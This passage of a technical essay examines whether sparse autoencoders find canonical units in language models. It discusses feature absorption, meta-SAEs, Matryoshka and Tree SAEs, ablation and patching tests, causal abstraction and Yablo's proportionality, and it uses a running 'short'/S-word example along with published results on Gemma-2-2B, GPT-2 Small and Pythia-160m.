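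To check that the decompositions made sense, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It succeeded 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such an SAE, and retraining only the encoder, made the reconstruction only slightly worse. So one can, to a fair extent, build the latents of a large SAE from those of a small one.

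The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, which isn't surprising if many latents are composites. In the running example, p accounts for half the squared length of p + c, and the other half is specific to "short". A meta-SAE with few meta-latents can learn p, which many words share, but doesn't have enough of them to give each word's private part its own. It is therefore better at finding parents than at finding what distinguishes their children.

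Meta-SAEs show that the latents of large SAEs are often not atomic. But a meta-SAE is still an SAE with a limit on the number of active units, so there is no particular reason to think its meta-latents are atomic either. One could presumably train a third SAE on them.

### From "SAEs don't find them" to "they don't exist"

A canonical set has to be unique, complete and atomic. Stitching is evidence that small SAEs aren't complete, and meta-SAEs are evidence that large ones aren't atomic, so increasing the dictionary size alone is unlikely to produce a canonical set. These results cover two fairly small models, and Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study very large SAEs.

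These results don't show that no canonical set exists. Someone who believes in true features can accept them all, explaining that a dictionary with 768 latents is incomplete because it is too small, and that one with 49,152 contains composites because the sparsity penalty rewards them. They can find the meta-SAE encouraging, since it finds the parts that the ordinary SAE had merged. The results about seeds are also compatible with this view. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the loss function, which has many local optima, and training can stop in different ones even if a single best dictionary exists.

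The case against canonical units is partly about the burden of proof. SAEs were the main reason to expect a unique list of units, but their results vary with dictionary size, random seed and sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's latents are best seen as a useful way to divide up the activation space, which one can divide further into narrower categories. That seems a reasonable default, but it is a conclusion about SAEs, and determining whether the model itself has preferred units would require a different kind of evidence.

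### Matryoshka SAEs

If the size of the dictionary determines the level of detail, one response is to keep several sizes at once. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, do this inside a single SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose several cut-off points m. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors at every cut-off:

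Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents only. The usual limit on active latents still applies. Latents near the start contribute to every reconstruction, so they have to be useful without the later ones.

The running example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose each dictionary has two latents, with cut-offs after the first and after both. A and B both have no error with two latents, so their errors differ only when the first latent is used alone. In A, the first latent is the parent, which is active on "short" and leaves an error of 1. Since "short" makes up 5% of words, the average error is 0.05. In B, the parent is inactive on "short" and leaves the whole vector p + c, so the error is 2 and the average is 0.10. Putting B's composite first raises the average error to 0.20, because it misses all the other S-words. A therefore has the lower loss unless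 the penalty for each active latent is above 1.

This argument depends on the frequencies. If "short" made up 20% of words and the other S-words only 5%, then with only the first latent in use, A's average error would be 0.20, while B's would be 0.05 if its composite latent came first. The loss rewards whatever explains the most at each cut-off. That is usually the more general concept, but not when a single child accounts for most of its parent's occurrences. A cut-off must also fall after the parent and before the child. Otherwise, every term in the loss includes both or neither, and the incentive for absorption returns.

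A milder problem is hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents mixes parent and child. When the first latent reconstructs the input alone, including a little of c can lower its error on "short". If its activation stays at 1, the sum of the two errors is lowest for the direction p + 0.11c. So in this example the Matryoshka loss replaces full absorption with a parent latent that includes a little of the child.

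Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on 20 planted features arranged in a tree, in which a feature can be present only if its parent is. An ordinary SAE with 20 latents showed absorption: parent latents did not activate when their children were active. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the planted directions with only small errors, but they adjusted its penalty during training to reach the planted average of 1.23 active features. As in the earlier example, choosing the planted L0 in a hierarchy assumes that dictionary A is correct.

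They then looked at a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which responded to "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity had latents for "Lily" and "Sue", as well as one for female words that still responded to such names.

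The main test used Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and cut-offs at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. With 40 latents active on average, the results against a BatchTopK SAE were:

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Bussmann and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the single most relevant latent for each of 35 tasks, such as recognising a profession or a language. Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK at every sparsity level, and beat all the other types when few latents were active. They were also much better at isolating concepts, for example at removing information about gender from a classifier meant to recognise professions. Their scores mostly held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, whereas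 those of other types often got worse. However, Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train and were slightly worse at reconstruction.

### Tree SAE and the definition of a parent

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents but doesn't record which latent is the parent of which. Researchers usually infer this afterwards from *activation coverage*, the share of the child's active inputs on which the parent is also active. *Tree SAE* shows that coverage can be misleading. It describes a latent that responds mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", and three other latents that were active only when it was. Two of the three were narrower latents about time, but the third responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". It still had full coverage because the time latent was weakly active on those words, and any activity above zero counts.

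*Tree SAE* adds a *reconstruction condition*. Let d\* be the direction of the child concept in the model's activations, and let d_c and d_p be the decoder directions of the two latents. The score is

min(d\* · d_c, d\* · d_p)

which is high only if both latents point towards the child concept. The political latent fails, because the time latent's direction has little in common with the direction for political words.

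The new condition isn't sufficient by itself either. One of the narrower latents responds to "Monday", and its concept direction is closer to a latent for the numerical prefixes "Mon" and "Poly" than to the time latent, so direction alone would make the prefix latent the better parent. *Tree SAE* therefore requires both conditions, so that the parent is general enough to cover the child and specific enough to be related to it.

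The weak point is d\*, since nobody knows a concept's true direction. *Tree SAE* estimates it by training a probe to detect when the child latent is active. This assumes that the latent corresponds to a real concept, and whether the same parent passes or fails can depend on the type of probe. In the running example, the probe that separates "short" from all other words by the widest margin points along c, because p doesn't help distinguish "short" from "snake". The parent then scores 0 in both dictionaries. A probe that subtracts the average vector for all other words from the average for "short" points along 0.79p + c, and the parent's cosine with it is 0.62.

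The SAE has a tree built into it. Each latent in a later layer is assigned a parent in an earlier layer and can be active only if that parent is active, which guarantees coverage. The loss sums errors layer by layer, as in a Matryoshka SAE. During training, latents that have stopped activating are periodically reassigned to parents that still leave a large error. Dictionary B is impossible for any latent and its parent, but latents without a parent can still be active freely, so the design doesn't exclude absorption everywhere.

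On GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs showed about as little feature absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs, and both showed much less than TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs also reconstructed the activations better than either. They had substantially more pairs that met both conditions, and siblings were active together less than 3% of the time. The larger number of pairs is less impressive than the other results because the training method directly enforces one of the conditions and encourages the other. *Tree SAE* reports that some assigned pairs still fail the reconstruction condition and that the rigid structure leaves many latents unused.

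Other designs build in a hierarchy differently. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) combines a small SAE for general concepts with specialised SAEs for their refinements, only a few of which are active on any input. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time based on what the previous ones left unexplained. This doesn't stop absorption, because if the dictionary contains p + c, that latent explains "short" best and leaves nothing for the parent latent to explain. In *Tree SAE*'s tests, matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but absorbed more than TopK.

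### Was the level in the model?

These methods show that absorption isn't inevitable, since a researcher who wants a latent for all S-words can train an SAE that has one. It is harder to say whether that latent was already a unit of the model or the training method created it.

The best argument that "female word" was in the model is that the Matryoshka SAE lost only two percentage points of explained variance on Gemma. If the grouping were arbitrary, forcing an early latent to represent it should damage the reconstruction noticeably, because the words would have no common direction to exploit. The Matryoshka SAE also did better on tasks outside its training loss, such as recognising professions and separating them from gender. When Bussmann and colleagues trained meta-SAEs on the decoder directions of both types, the meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance for BatchTopK but only 42% for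 Matryoshka. The Matryoshka latents had fewer parts in common, as one would expect if the shared parents had latents of their own.

This evidence supports the claim that the parent's direction is present in the activations and that one can isolate it with little effort. Defenders of the composite can accept this, since dictionary B also contains p. In the running example, a model that represents "short" as a single unit, p + c, produces exactly the same activations as a model that represents it in two parts. A Matryoshka SAE would return dictionary A for both models, so we can't use its output to determine which kind of model we have. The tasks are also not fully neutral. Most of them test broad categories that people have chosen, and a method designed to preserve general latents should do well on them whatever the model's own units are.

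Bussmann and colleagues' variations on their own method also show that absorption doesn't depend on the language model alone. An ordinary BatchTopK SAE is a Matryoshka SAE with a single cut-off, and researchers can choose from a range of settings between the two. With the model held fixed, absorption rose when they used three cut-offs instead of five, fell slightly with ten, and rose again when they gave more weight to the full dictionary.

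The settings can also be compared by how well the model still predicts text when its activations are replaced with the SAE's reconstruction, but this doesn't clearly favour either level. It is a better test than variance explained because it depends on what the later layers use. At higher levels of activity, Matryoshka SAEs matched the others on this test despite their worse reconstruction, which is perhaps the strongest point in their favour. Among the variations, however, the settings with more absorption preserved the model's predictions better, and the setting with ten cut-offs preserved them clearly worse. Those SAEs had less training than the main ones, and Bussmann and colleagues report that the gap to BatchTopK disappears with more training, larger dictionaries and more active latents.

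Models that play chess and Othello provide the closest thing to an independent check, because researchers can list features of the board that a good player should represent. Bussmann and colleagues found that keeping the general latents gave Matryoshka SAEs no clear advantage on these models. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the board about as well as other types of SAE with up to about 150 active latents, and slightly worse with more. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that this may partly be because 150 active latents is a large number for the chess model, which has only 512 dimensions. They give more weight to the Gemma results because they are mainly interested in large language models, which are closer to real applications.

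## Interventions that test which unit the model uses

Dictionaries A and B rebuild the same activations, but a model's later layers compute the output from those activations in a particular way. One could therefore define the true unit as whatever that computation depends on. Researchers can test what it depends on by changing part of an activation vector and measuring the effect on the output.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as *necessary* for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and *sufficient* if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Ablation tests necessity by setting a unit's activation to zero, and patching tests sufficiency by copying a unit's activation from one run of the model into another.

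### The word "short" in Gemma-2-2B

The running example comes from work by Chanin and colleagues, who gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that list a few words with their first letters and end with a word whose first letter is missing. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus the average score for the other letters. They inserted an SAE at the position of the last word and added back its reconstruction error, so inserting it didn't change the output.

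The layer 3 SAE has about 16,000 latents and an average L0 of 59. Latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not activate on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a probe detects the S in the activations. Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", activates instead.

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction. Ablating it reduced the measure by more than 6, while ablating any other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and ablated what was left, there was no significant effect.

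The parent makes up much less of the composite here than in the running example. If we take the probe's direction as p, only about 1.4% of the squared length of latent 1085's direction lies along it. The shared parent would give two such latents for different S-words a cosine of about 0.014, which is about as much as unrelated directions overlap in a space of two thousand dimensions. Someone comparing pairs of decoder directions could easily miss the absorbed parent, but ablation makes it obvious.

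Chanin and colleagues conclude that the part along the probe's direction causes the behaviour. This is probably right, but neither ablation removes that part alone. Suppose the later layers could also compute the first letter from the rest of the vector for "short". Ablating the whole latent would then remove both sources, and ablating only the rest would leave the probe's direction in place, so neither result would change. An experiment that removes p and keeps everything else is still needed.

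### Counting absorbed words

Chanin and colleagues defined an *absorption rate* to measure how common such cases are. They first find a letter's main latents by training classifiers on the k most useful latents and increasing k. If an extra latent improves the classifier enough, they count it as a main latent, as happens with the separate latents for capital and lower-case L. They then collect the test words on which none of the main latents activate even though the probe correctly detects the letter.

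For each of these words (or a random 200, if a letter has more), they estimate the effect of ablating each latent with a gradient-based approximation. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect points at least slightly along the probe's direction and has a much larger effect than the next latent. The rate is

absorbed words / words whose letter the probe correctly detects

They chose the thresholds by inspecting the data, and report that other values in a fairly wide range work about as well.

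| Requirement | Threshold | Range that should work similarly |
|---|---|---|
| An extra latent belongs to the main group | F1 rises by more than 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| The absorbing latent points towards the probe | Cosine above 0.025 | 0 to 0.05 |
| One latent dominates | Effect at least 1.0 above the next | 0.5 to 3.0 |

The absorption rate was higher in SAEs with more latents (65,000 instead of 16,000) and in SAEs with a lower L0. It varied widely from letter to letter but showed no obvious pattern across layers. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including TopK SAEs on Llama.

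These rates are probably underestimates, because the metric misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the parent latent stays weakly active, as it did on some inputs in the synthetic run with a varying parent.

Gemma's later layers are the same whichever SAE a researcher inserts. So if the latent that seems responsible for the S in "short" changes with the SAE's width or L0, some, and possibly all, of those latents do not match a unit that the model uses. This is equally a problem for treating an absorbing latent or a particular SAE's parent latent as the model's own unit.

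The metric also stops working after layer 17. At around layer 18, attention copies the first letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so ablating anything at the word's position then has little effect. Chanin and colleagues believe absorption continues in later layers, though they can no longer show that the absorbing latents affect the answer. Under a strictly causal criterion, the parent's direction at the word's position is no longer a unit for this task after that point, even if a probe can still find it there.

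They also suggest a version that replaces ablation with a ratio, the share of the activation's component along the probe's direction that a latent supplies. In the running example, B's composite supplies all of it on "short", and a latent with the direction c + 0.6p supplies 60%. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a later metric by Karvonen and colleagues that measures contributions in this way and gives more consistent results across layers. It also takes less compute, but it no longer tests whether the model uses the direction and relies entirely on the probe for that.

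### Searching for absorption without a probe

A researcher needs to know which concept to look for before training a probe, but might be able to detect absorption without knowing this by measuring the effects of the latents themselves. In dictionary B, ablating the composite on "short" removes p and c, so it affects anything later in the model that depends on either. Ablating the parent latent on "snake" affects only what depends on p. The two latents therefore share some effects, even though they are never active on the same word.

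Researchers tried to use this pattern to identify absorption in Gemma-2-2B. They took pairs of latents that didn't occur together in a dataset of about a million prompts, ablated each latent, and recorded the effects on the latents of a second SAE at a later layer. The similarity of these effects didn't separate absorption cases from the other pairs, as they had hoped it would. Pairs that looked like absorption appeared at both ends of the similarity range.

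Some of the pairs with similar effects seemed unrelated, a problem that more data might fix. Others did occur together once someone wrote a suitable prompt. A third group consisted of latents for single tokens, such as "Barack" and "Obama". Two different tokens can't occupy the same position, and these two presumably lead to similar predictions, so their latents exclude each other and have similar effects without any absorption. More data wouldn't help with such pairs, because siblings in an ordinary hierarchy also exclude each other and share effects.

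Another weakness of the method is that the second SAE may absorb too. Suppose it has the same two latents as dictionary B. Ablating the composite on "short" then switches off only the second SAE's composite, and ablating the parent latent on "snake" switches off only the second SAE's parent latent. The two ablations no longer share an effect, although p is still as important to the model. Measuring effects with an SAE therefore requires choosing between A and B again.

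### Word families in Pythia-160m

*HiPACE* uses whole families of concepts as its unit. Its theorem concerns parent-only coding, the merger that loses the differences between children. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of the predicted trade-off in public TopK SAEs for Pythia-160m. They built the families from WordNet nouns whose children are single tokens, using 50 families to develop the test and new ones to check it.

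Their first test failed. They had preregistered a prediction that two measures of each word family would have a correlation of −0.6 or lower: how often its words share the same most active latent, and its estimated penalty threshold. The correlation was +0.41. They traced much of this to family size, since a latent is more likely to come top by chance in a small family.

Zhang and colleagues then developed a measure based on decoder directions. It is how closely the dictionary matches the family's shared direction, minus how closely it matches the children's directions on average. After controlling for family size, this gap had a correlation of −0.681 with the predicted ordering at layer 6 and −0.933 at layer 11. They then applied the same procedure, unchanged, to families they hadn't used before, 75 at layer 6 and 41 at layer 11, where the correlations were −0.605 and −0.914.

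Random groupings didn't reproduce these results. Zhang and colleagues tested both correlations against groupings in which each family's children were replaced with children from other families, and both had p = 0.002, the lowest value possible with 500 draws. The successful measure used the family's average at layer 6, but the main direction in which its members vary at layer 11. At layer 11, the measure based on the average was not distinguishable from random groupings (p = 0.108). The random groups also weren't matched to the real ones on word frequency or several other properties.

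Even a perfect correlation would provide little information about A and B. Suppose each score is the highest cosine between a concept's vector and any decoder direction. The parent scores 1 in both dictionaries. The vector for "short" scores 0.71 in A and 1 in B, so the gap between parent and child is 0.29 in A and 0 in B. A dictionary containing only p also has a gap of 0.29. A large gap could therefore mean either that the differences between the children are lost or that those differences have their own latents.

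Zhang and colleagues also added or removed directions at layer 6 of the model and measured the score for the correct parent category relative to others.

| Intervention at layer 6 | Median change in score |
|---|---|
| Add the parent direction | +0.0523 |
| Add the child direction | +0.0523 |
| Add the parent direction with its sign reversed | −0.0474 |
| Add a random direction | −0.0003 |
| Ablate the parent direction | −0.0086 |

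The random control and the sign reversal show that the effect depends on the direction, not just on disturbing the model. But the parent and child directions had the same effect, so the experiment can't show which of them is the unit the model uses. Zhang and colleagues accept this and attribute the effect to the subspace that the family shares.

The tie could arise because the child direction, p + c, contains the parent direction, p. If the output depends only on p, adding either direction changes it by the same amount. If both directions are first scaled to length 1, equal effects would instead mean that the output also responds to c, about 0.41 times as strongly as to p. Adding c alone would distinguish between these explanations. Zhang and colleagues also call for interventions in which the parent and child directions are perpendicular.

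Adding the parent direction was sufficient to raise the score a little, but ablating it had only a sixth of the effect, and it remains unclear whether the direction is necessary in ordinary prompts. Joshi and colleagues warn against inferring necessity from sufficiency, because several components can each be sufficient while none is necessary. They classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed.

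### The same computation described by A and B

Suppose a later layer calculates the score for the letter S as p·x, where x is the activation vector. This single dot product with p gives both "snake" and "short" a score of 1.

Another model might treat "short" as a special case. It could have one reader for "short" and another for the remaining S-words, and add their outputs:

ReLU(c·x) + ReLU((p − c)·x)

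where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. These are the encoder weights from dictionary B, and this model also gives both words a score of 1. Ablating each latent on "short" has the following results:

| Latent ablated on "short" | Vector left | Score with one reader | Score with two readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | p + c | 1 | 1 |
| Parent in A | c | 0 | 1 |
| Child in A | p | 1 | 1 |
| Parent in B | p + c | 1 | 1 |
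| Composite in B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the model with one reader, a researcher with dictionary A finds that the parent latent is responsible for the S in "short" and the child latent is irrelevant, while a researcher with dictionary B finds that the composite is responsible and the parent latent is irrelevant. Neither is mistaken, because each dictionary divides the same total effect among its latents. Either researcher could predict the other's results by knowing that the score is p·x.

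A researcher who has only dictionary B can't tell the two models apart, since the last two rows are the same for both. The follow-up experiment on latent 1085 doesn't help, because removing everything except the probe's direction corresponds to ablating the child in A, and both models again have a score of 1. The models differ only in the row that removes p and keeps c. That edit is a latent ablation in A, but a researcher who knows p can make it without an SAE.

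### Edits that could separate the two models

If later layers have a single reader for the letter S, removing p should lower the score by a similar amount on every S-word. If they have two readers, removing p would lower the score on "snake" but not on "short". The experiment would test many words and estimate p from a separate set. The average effect could be misleading, since a few special cases like "short" would hardly change it.

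Adding a parent direction to words that normally lack it tests whether its effect extends to new children. If the model looked up the first letter of each word separately, the direction for "starts with T" would do nothing when added to "short". In a similar test, Chanin and colleagues set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and the latent for a random new letter to its average activation on words that start with that letter. In layers 7 to 9, the best SAEs could often make the model answer with the new letter. This is fairly good evidence that later parts of the model respond to a letter's direction regardless of the word.

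The swap worked completely on some words and not at all on others, and absorption could explain some of the failures. In dictionary A, replacing the S-latent with another letter's latent, whose direction is q, turns "short" into q + c. In dictionary B, the S-latent is already inactive on "short", so the swap adds q without removing p. The result is p + c + q, and the two letters are tied. Narrower SAEs, which absorb less, gave better results, although Chanin and colleagues connect this to those SAEs' higher F1 scores. Swapping the probe's directions instead of latents would avoid the problem and show more clearly how general the readers are.

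A third test is to edit the child's part and check that the parent's behaviour stays the same. The perpendicularity condition in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* is a geometric version of this idea. Deleting c isn't enough to test it, because both models still score 1. Doubling c is more informative, because the single reader still gives 1 on p + 2c but the two readers give 2.

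Measuring the angle between p and c can't replace this experiment. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), parent and child concepts from WordNet have an average cosine of about 0.72, and the difference between them is almost perpendicular to the parent. But Nava and Wyart showed that word co-occurrence alone can produce right angles like these. Even if p and c are exactly perpendicular, a later layer may respond to both.

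The hierarchy makes all of the most informative edits unnatural. No text produces c without p, so removing p from "short" creates an activation the model has never processed, and the model's response might not reflect how it normally works. Joshi and colleagues raise a similar concern about steering, in which researchers add a direction to push the output one way. A direction can control the output reliably without being part of the model's natural computation. Smaller edits are less likely to cause this problem. In the example, even halving p would lower the single reader's score to 0.5 and leave the other model's at 1.

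### Red, scarlet and proportional causes

Even if these experiments all succeed and the S score depends on p alone, p may not be the right unit for everything the model does with "short". Knowing the first letter is of little use when a prompt asks for the opposite of "short".

A well-known philosophical example of this kind comes from Stephen Yablo's 1992 paper "Mental Causation". As *Proportionality* (2021) explains it, a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets, and she pecks at a scarlet one. Yablo thinks it is better to say that the red colour caused the peck than that the scarlet colour did, and in this case he holds that the second claim is false. Scarlet is too specific, since Sophie would have pecked at any other red. Yablo calls a cause *proportional* when it is specific enough for its effect but no more specific than necessary.

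The level this test identifies depends on the effect. When the model answers "S", the proportional cause is that the word starts with S, because any other S-word would have had the same result. When it answers "long" to a question about opposites, the proportional cause is the word "short", because "snake" would have led to a different answer. Both causes can be present in the same activation vector, and they don't have to compete. *Determining the Mental to Physical Relationship* describes Yablo's view that a general property and a specific version of it can both cause the same effect, so in a sense Sophie pecks both because the target is red and because it is scarlet.

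For spelling, proportionality counts against both latents in dictionary B because both are too specific: the composite is narrower than the cause, and the parent latent covers every S-word except "short". Only the condition "either latent is active" identifies the right cause. For the question about opposites, proportionality favours the child over the parent, but it doesn't decide whether the child's unit is c or p + c, since the same words contain both. Another edit, removing p from "short", would test this. If the answer stays "long", c is enough, and if it changes, the model is using more of the composite.

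Proportionality also depends on the alternatives considered. In a prompt where all the other words start with T, "starts with S" and "is the word 'short'" make the same difference to the answer. One has to try other S-words to see that the more general cause is better.

### Valid descriptions at several levels

Yablo's test picks out the best cause for a given effect. *Causal abstraction* instead tests whether a simplified description of a system is accurate, and more than one description can pass. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers already have all the low-level causal facts about a neural network, because they know every weight, but want a simpler account that is still faithful. A high-level description is faithful if changing one of its variables has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

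One description of the spelling task could have a single yes-or-no variable for whether the word starts with S. Another could have a variable with three values ("short", another S-word, and neither), where the first two lead to the answer "S". Merging those two values gives the simpler description. Geiger and colleagues call this a *value merge*. They build abstractions from this and two other operations, merging several variables into one and leaving variables out. If only one part of the model reads p, both descriptions can be faithful, and they differ only in detail.

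A researcher can test a description by running the model on "tree" while giving one internal variable the value it has on "short". If that variable represents the first letter, the answer should change to "S". A concept may be spread over many neurons, so Geiger and colleagues let the researcher first convert the activations into new coordinates, if the conversion is reversible. Dictionaries A and B are two such sets of coordinates. In a model with one reader, the score is f₁ in A's coordinates and g₁ + g₂ in B's, where f and g are the activations of A's and B's latents. A's formula is simpler, but both remain correct for any non-negative values a researcher gives the latents.

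Some descriptions still fail under intervention. In the model with two readers, the score is still g₁ + g₂ in B's coordinates, but in A's it is the larger of f₁ and f₂. The claim that the score equals f₁ would be correct for every natural word, but it would fail if we set f₁ to 0 and f₂ to 1. B gives the simpler description of that model. Causal evidence can therefore favour either dictionary for a particular computation, which sparsity and reconstruction error can't do.

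Williams and colleagues cite causal abstraction to support their view that descriptions at different levels can serve different purposes. But *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) regards causal abstraction as necessary for a valid interpretation and cites recent arguments that it is not sufficient. The same paper argues that the standard definition is hard to apply to partly correct explanations because it is all-or-nothing. Geiger and colleagues provide an approximate version, which can score a description by how often it correctly predicts the result of an intervention. This version would suit a model that uses p for most S-words and treats a few common ones separately.

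How finely the units need to be separated also depends on their intended use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require only the right subspace, while editing its knowledge requires the individual elements within that subspace. The Pythia interventions meet the standard for steering, because both the parent and the child direction could push the output towards a category. Changing what a model has learned about "short" without affecting other S-words would be a much stricter test, since an edit along the composite p + c would also change the part that "short" shares with "snake".

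## Human labels as the standard

People use an SAE through its labels. Someone looks at the texts that activate a latent, labels it "starts with S", and then treats it as a detector for that property. So one could judge latents by their labels alone, regardless of what the model uses. A good latent would then be active exactly when its label applies.

Chanin and colleagues use roughly this standard. They note that "interpretable" has no agreed meaning in the field, and they call a latent interpretable if it behaves the way it seems to when someone inspects its activations. A latent with hidden gaps is not interpretable by this definition, even if its strongest examples look sensible. They also define a feature as an idealised concept that the model represents and people can interpret, so human concepts are part of their definition.

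### First-letter latents against probes

Spelling is a convenient test because anyone can check the labels. For each of the 26 letters, Chanin and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma-2-2B's activations and picked the SAE latent whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe's direction. They then compared the two on words that the probe hadn't seen in training. *Precision* is the share of a latent's activations that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the letter's words that activate it. F1 combines the two:

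F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

No SAE did as well as the probes. In SAEs with a low L0, the letter latents tended to be precise but missed many words. With a high L0, they caught more words but also responded to wrong ones. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50–100 in later layers. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal, because results differ from letter to letter.

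The low recall at low L0 fits the higher absorption rates in those SAEs. Absorption doesn't explain the low precision at high L0.

If latent 6510, the "starts with S" latent, has an F1 of 0.81 and activates only on S-words, it misses about 32% of them. If some of its activations are wrong, it misses fewer at the same F1. In either case, "short" can account for only a tiny part of its errors.

### Two latents for L

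An SAE may spread a concept over several latents, which makes testing only one unfair. *K-sparse probing* tests a small group instead. The researcher trains a probe on all the latents, with an L1 penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They then keep the k latents with the largest weights and train an ordinary probe on those alone. Chanin and colleagues used this method, with every k from 1 to 15, to find each letter's main latents when computing their absorption rate.

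In the SAE with separate latents for capital and lower-case L, F1 for L jumped between k = 1 and k = 2, while F1 for N stayed roughly constant. Jumps of this kind were between 0.05 and 0.1, so Chanin and colleagues set their threshold for a split at 0.03.

They accept the split for L, and add that a researcher might even prefer the pair to a single latent, but they reject an S-latent with scattered exceptions. F1 for single latents would suggest the opposite verdict, as the running example shows (20% other S-words, 5% "short"):

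| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent latent in A, for S-words | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Parent latent in B, for S-words | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Either latent in B, for S-words | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Capital-L latent, if half of L-words have a capital | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The capital-L latent misses far more of its letter than B's parent latent does, and is acceptable only because a second latent covers everything it misses. But B's composite also covers everything that B's parent misses. Adding the composite raises F1 by 0.11, well above the 0.03 threshold, so under the rule "short" would count as one of the main latents for S, and dictionary B would count as having no absorption.

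A child counts as a split if it is common and as absorption if it is rare. If it makes up a share s of its parent's words, adding its latent raises F1 by s/(2 − s), which exceeds the threshold of 0.03 when s is above about 5.8%. In the real test, "short" is one of a great many words that start with S, so its share is well below 5.8%. Treating the two cases differently is practical, because a researcher can easily keep track of two latents but not of a hundred latents with one word each. However, this convenience doesn't make the large pieces any truer than the small ones.

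### A position attribute in ten pieces

A few months before Chanin and colleagues named absorption, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) reported a more extreme split in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They studied how GPT-2 Small performs indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with the correct name, "Mary".

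Makelov and colleagues described each prompt by three attributes, which were the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first. For each value of an attribute, they averaged the activations over all prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average. This gave them a dictionary whose labels were correct by construction. To change an attribute, they subtracted the vector for its old value and added the vector for the new one. The model's prediction then matched its prediction for a prompt with that change more than 80% of the time, so the attributes the researchers chose fit the model's computation reasonably well.

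The SAEs did worse. With SAEs trained on prompts from the task, exchanging a few latents could change the order of the names, but edits to the name that appears once had only a small effect. With SAEs trained on general web text, a clear effect often required changing 32 or more latents. Makelov and colleagues didn't tune the SAEs thoroughly, so these results are weak evidence of what a better-trained SAE could do.

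The split appeared in one of the model's attention heads. The order of the names has only two values, so two latents would be enough. The SAEs often used ten or more, each active on a small group of prompts that shared the same order but nothing else the researchers could identify. Makelov and colleagues write that this "does not necessarily mean that the SAE failed", because the two-valued attribute may not belong to the best sparse description of the activations. In their toy example, the data form two round clouds of points. An SAE with enough latents in random directions had a lower loss than an ideal SAE with one latent per cloud, whatever the L1 coefficient.

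Another result from the same head is harder to excuse. Both names were present in the head's activations, and ablating either one affected the model's answer by a similar amount. Yet the SAEs learned clear latents for many of the names that appear once and for few of the repeated ones. The vectors for the names that appear once are slightly longer, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank them, more latents for the repeated names appeared. The model uses both names, so an SAE that finds only the one with the longer vector has missed something on almost any view of what it should find.

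### When an exception is arbitrary

Chanin and colleagues object to absorption because its exceptions look arbitrary, as in "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'", whereas "has a capital L" is a familiar distinction. But if the target concept is "S-word other than 'short'", A's parent latent is the one that makes errors, and its F1 falls to 0.89.

Makelov and colleagues explain in a footnote why precision and recall can't settle this. Every latent is perfectly described by "whatever activates this latent". A useful description must also be simple, which they concede is harder to formalise. One could measure simplicity by the length of the shortest description, but that length depends on the language. In a language with a single word for S-words other than "short", A's parent latent would have the awkward description.

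Defining simplicity by the model's activation space instead of a human language doesn't help either. We could call a property simple if a single flat boundary separates the inputs that have it from those that don't, but B's parent latent, with encoder weights p − c, already defines such a boundary.

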